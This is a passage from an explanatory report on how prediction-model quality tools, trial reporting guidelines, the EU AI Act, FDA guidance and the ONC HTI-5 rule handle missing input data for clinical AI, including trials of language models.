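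*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) replaces a 2019 tool for judging the quality of prediction studies and their risk of bias. It has 16 questions about developing models and 18 about evaluating them. Both sets cover whether researchers handled participants with missing data appropriately and whether the predictors would be available when doctors were meant to use the model. A chest-pain model meant for use on arrival would fail the availability question if it needed a troponin result. But a model could pass if the hospital generally offers the test it needs, even if many patients there never have it. Moons and colleagues describe the use of prediction models in healthcare as largely unregulated.

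For randomized trials, CONSORT-AI includes an item on poor-quality or unavailable input data. Researchers should report how much was missing, how they identified and handled it, whether they required a minimum standard, and what happened to patients whose data fell short. In the first vote, 77% of the expert panel supported the item, short of the 80% required for inclusion in the checklist. It passed with 97% after rewording.

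Trials of the newest models have not followed it. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, reviewed 74 reports of trials, nearly all of language models, with 24,150 participants in total. They divided the item into eight questions, and none of the 72 reports to which it applied satisfied every applicable question. This strict standard does not explain the result, because the reports satisfied only 5.3% of the applicable questions on average.

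Ko and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the item, whose drafters had in mind images and other signals that researchers can check against a technical standard, such as image resolution. A language model receives whatever the user types during the trial, and nobody can count the missing values in a free-text message without deciding what it should have contained. Ko and colleagues therefore recommend guidelines written for generative AI. These are most needed for tools that patients use directly, which about half of the reports covered, because patients are less likely than doctors to know what they have left out.

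### Legal rules in late 2026

The EU AI Act has the broadest requirements, but its duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Developers will have to use training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete for the system's purpose. This requirement covers the datasets used to develop a model, not the record of the patient being diagnosed. Completeness and representativeness can also conflict, because a developer who discarded every incomplete record would make the dataset more complete but less representative, and the model would be less well prepared for real patients.

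The Act's rules on instructions and use apply more directly to the individual record. The instructions must include specifications for the input data where appropriate, and a hospital that controls the input must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these duties until December 2, 2027 for systems on the Act's list, such as those for emergency triage, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

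In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device but exempts some programs that support clinicians. Exempt programs must let the clinician independently review the basis for their recommendations. FDA guidance from 2022 recommended that these programs point out relevant unknowns, including missing or corrupted input values. This recommendation addresses hidden gaps in individual records, but it is not binding. In January 2026, the FDA issued a revised version of the guidance that relaxed some of its other limits.

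From January 2025, the federal health-IT office, ONC, required certified record software that offered a predictive tool to give users 31 facts about it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists them by type, including the tool's intended population, known risks and limits, training data and performance. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that on October 26, 2026, ONC finalized a rule called HTI-5 that removes this disclosure requirement, which the trade press compares to a "model card".

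The change is part of a wider reduction in certification requirements. The rule cuts 14 criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). It is narrower than the version ONC proposed in December 2025 (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*). Most of it takes effect on December 27, 2026, and the rest on January 1, 2027 (ONC, 2026, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*).

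The loss matters most for untested patterns, because a hospital could have used the facts about training data and validation to judge whether a model suited its own records. It will now have to ask the developer for those facts. The loss matters less for hidden gaps. The 31 facts described the tool as a whole, so a doctor could not have used them to see which of a particular patient's results were missing.

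None of these guidelines or laws sets a minimum record that a diagnostic model must have before it gives a prediction. CONSORT-AI comes closest, but it only recommends that researchers report a minimum if they used one. A single legal minimum would be hard to write because the importance of a missing value depends on the model, the disease and the rest of the record. Regulators could instead require each developer to state which combinations of predictors may be missing, publish test results for those combinations, and have the software withhold or flag predictions when any other combination is missing. The EU's rule on input specifications could support this requirement once it applies, although the words "where appropriate" let developers argue that their model needs no minimum.
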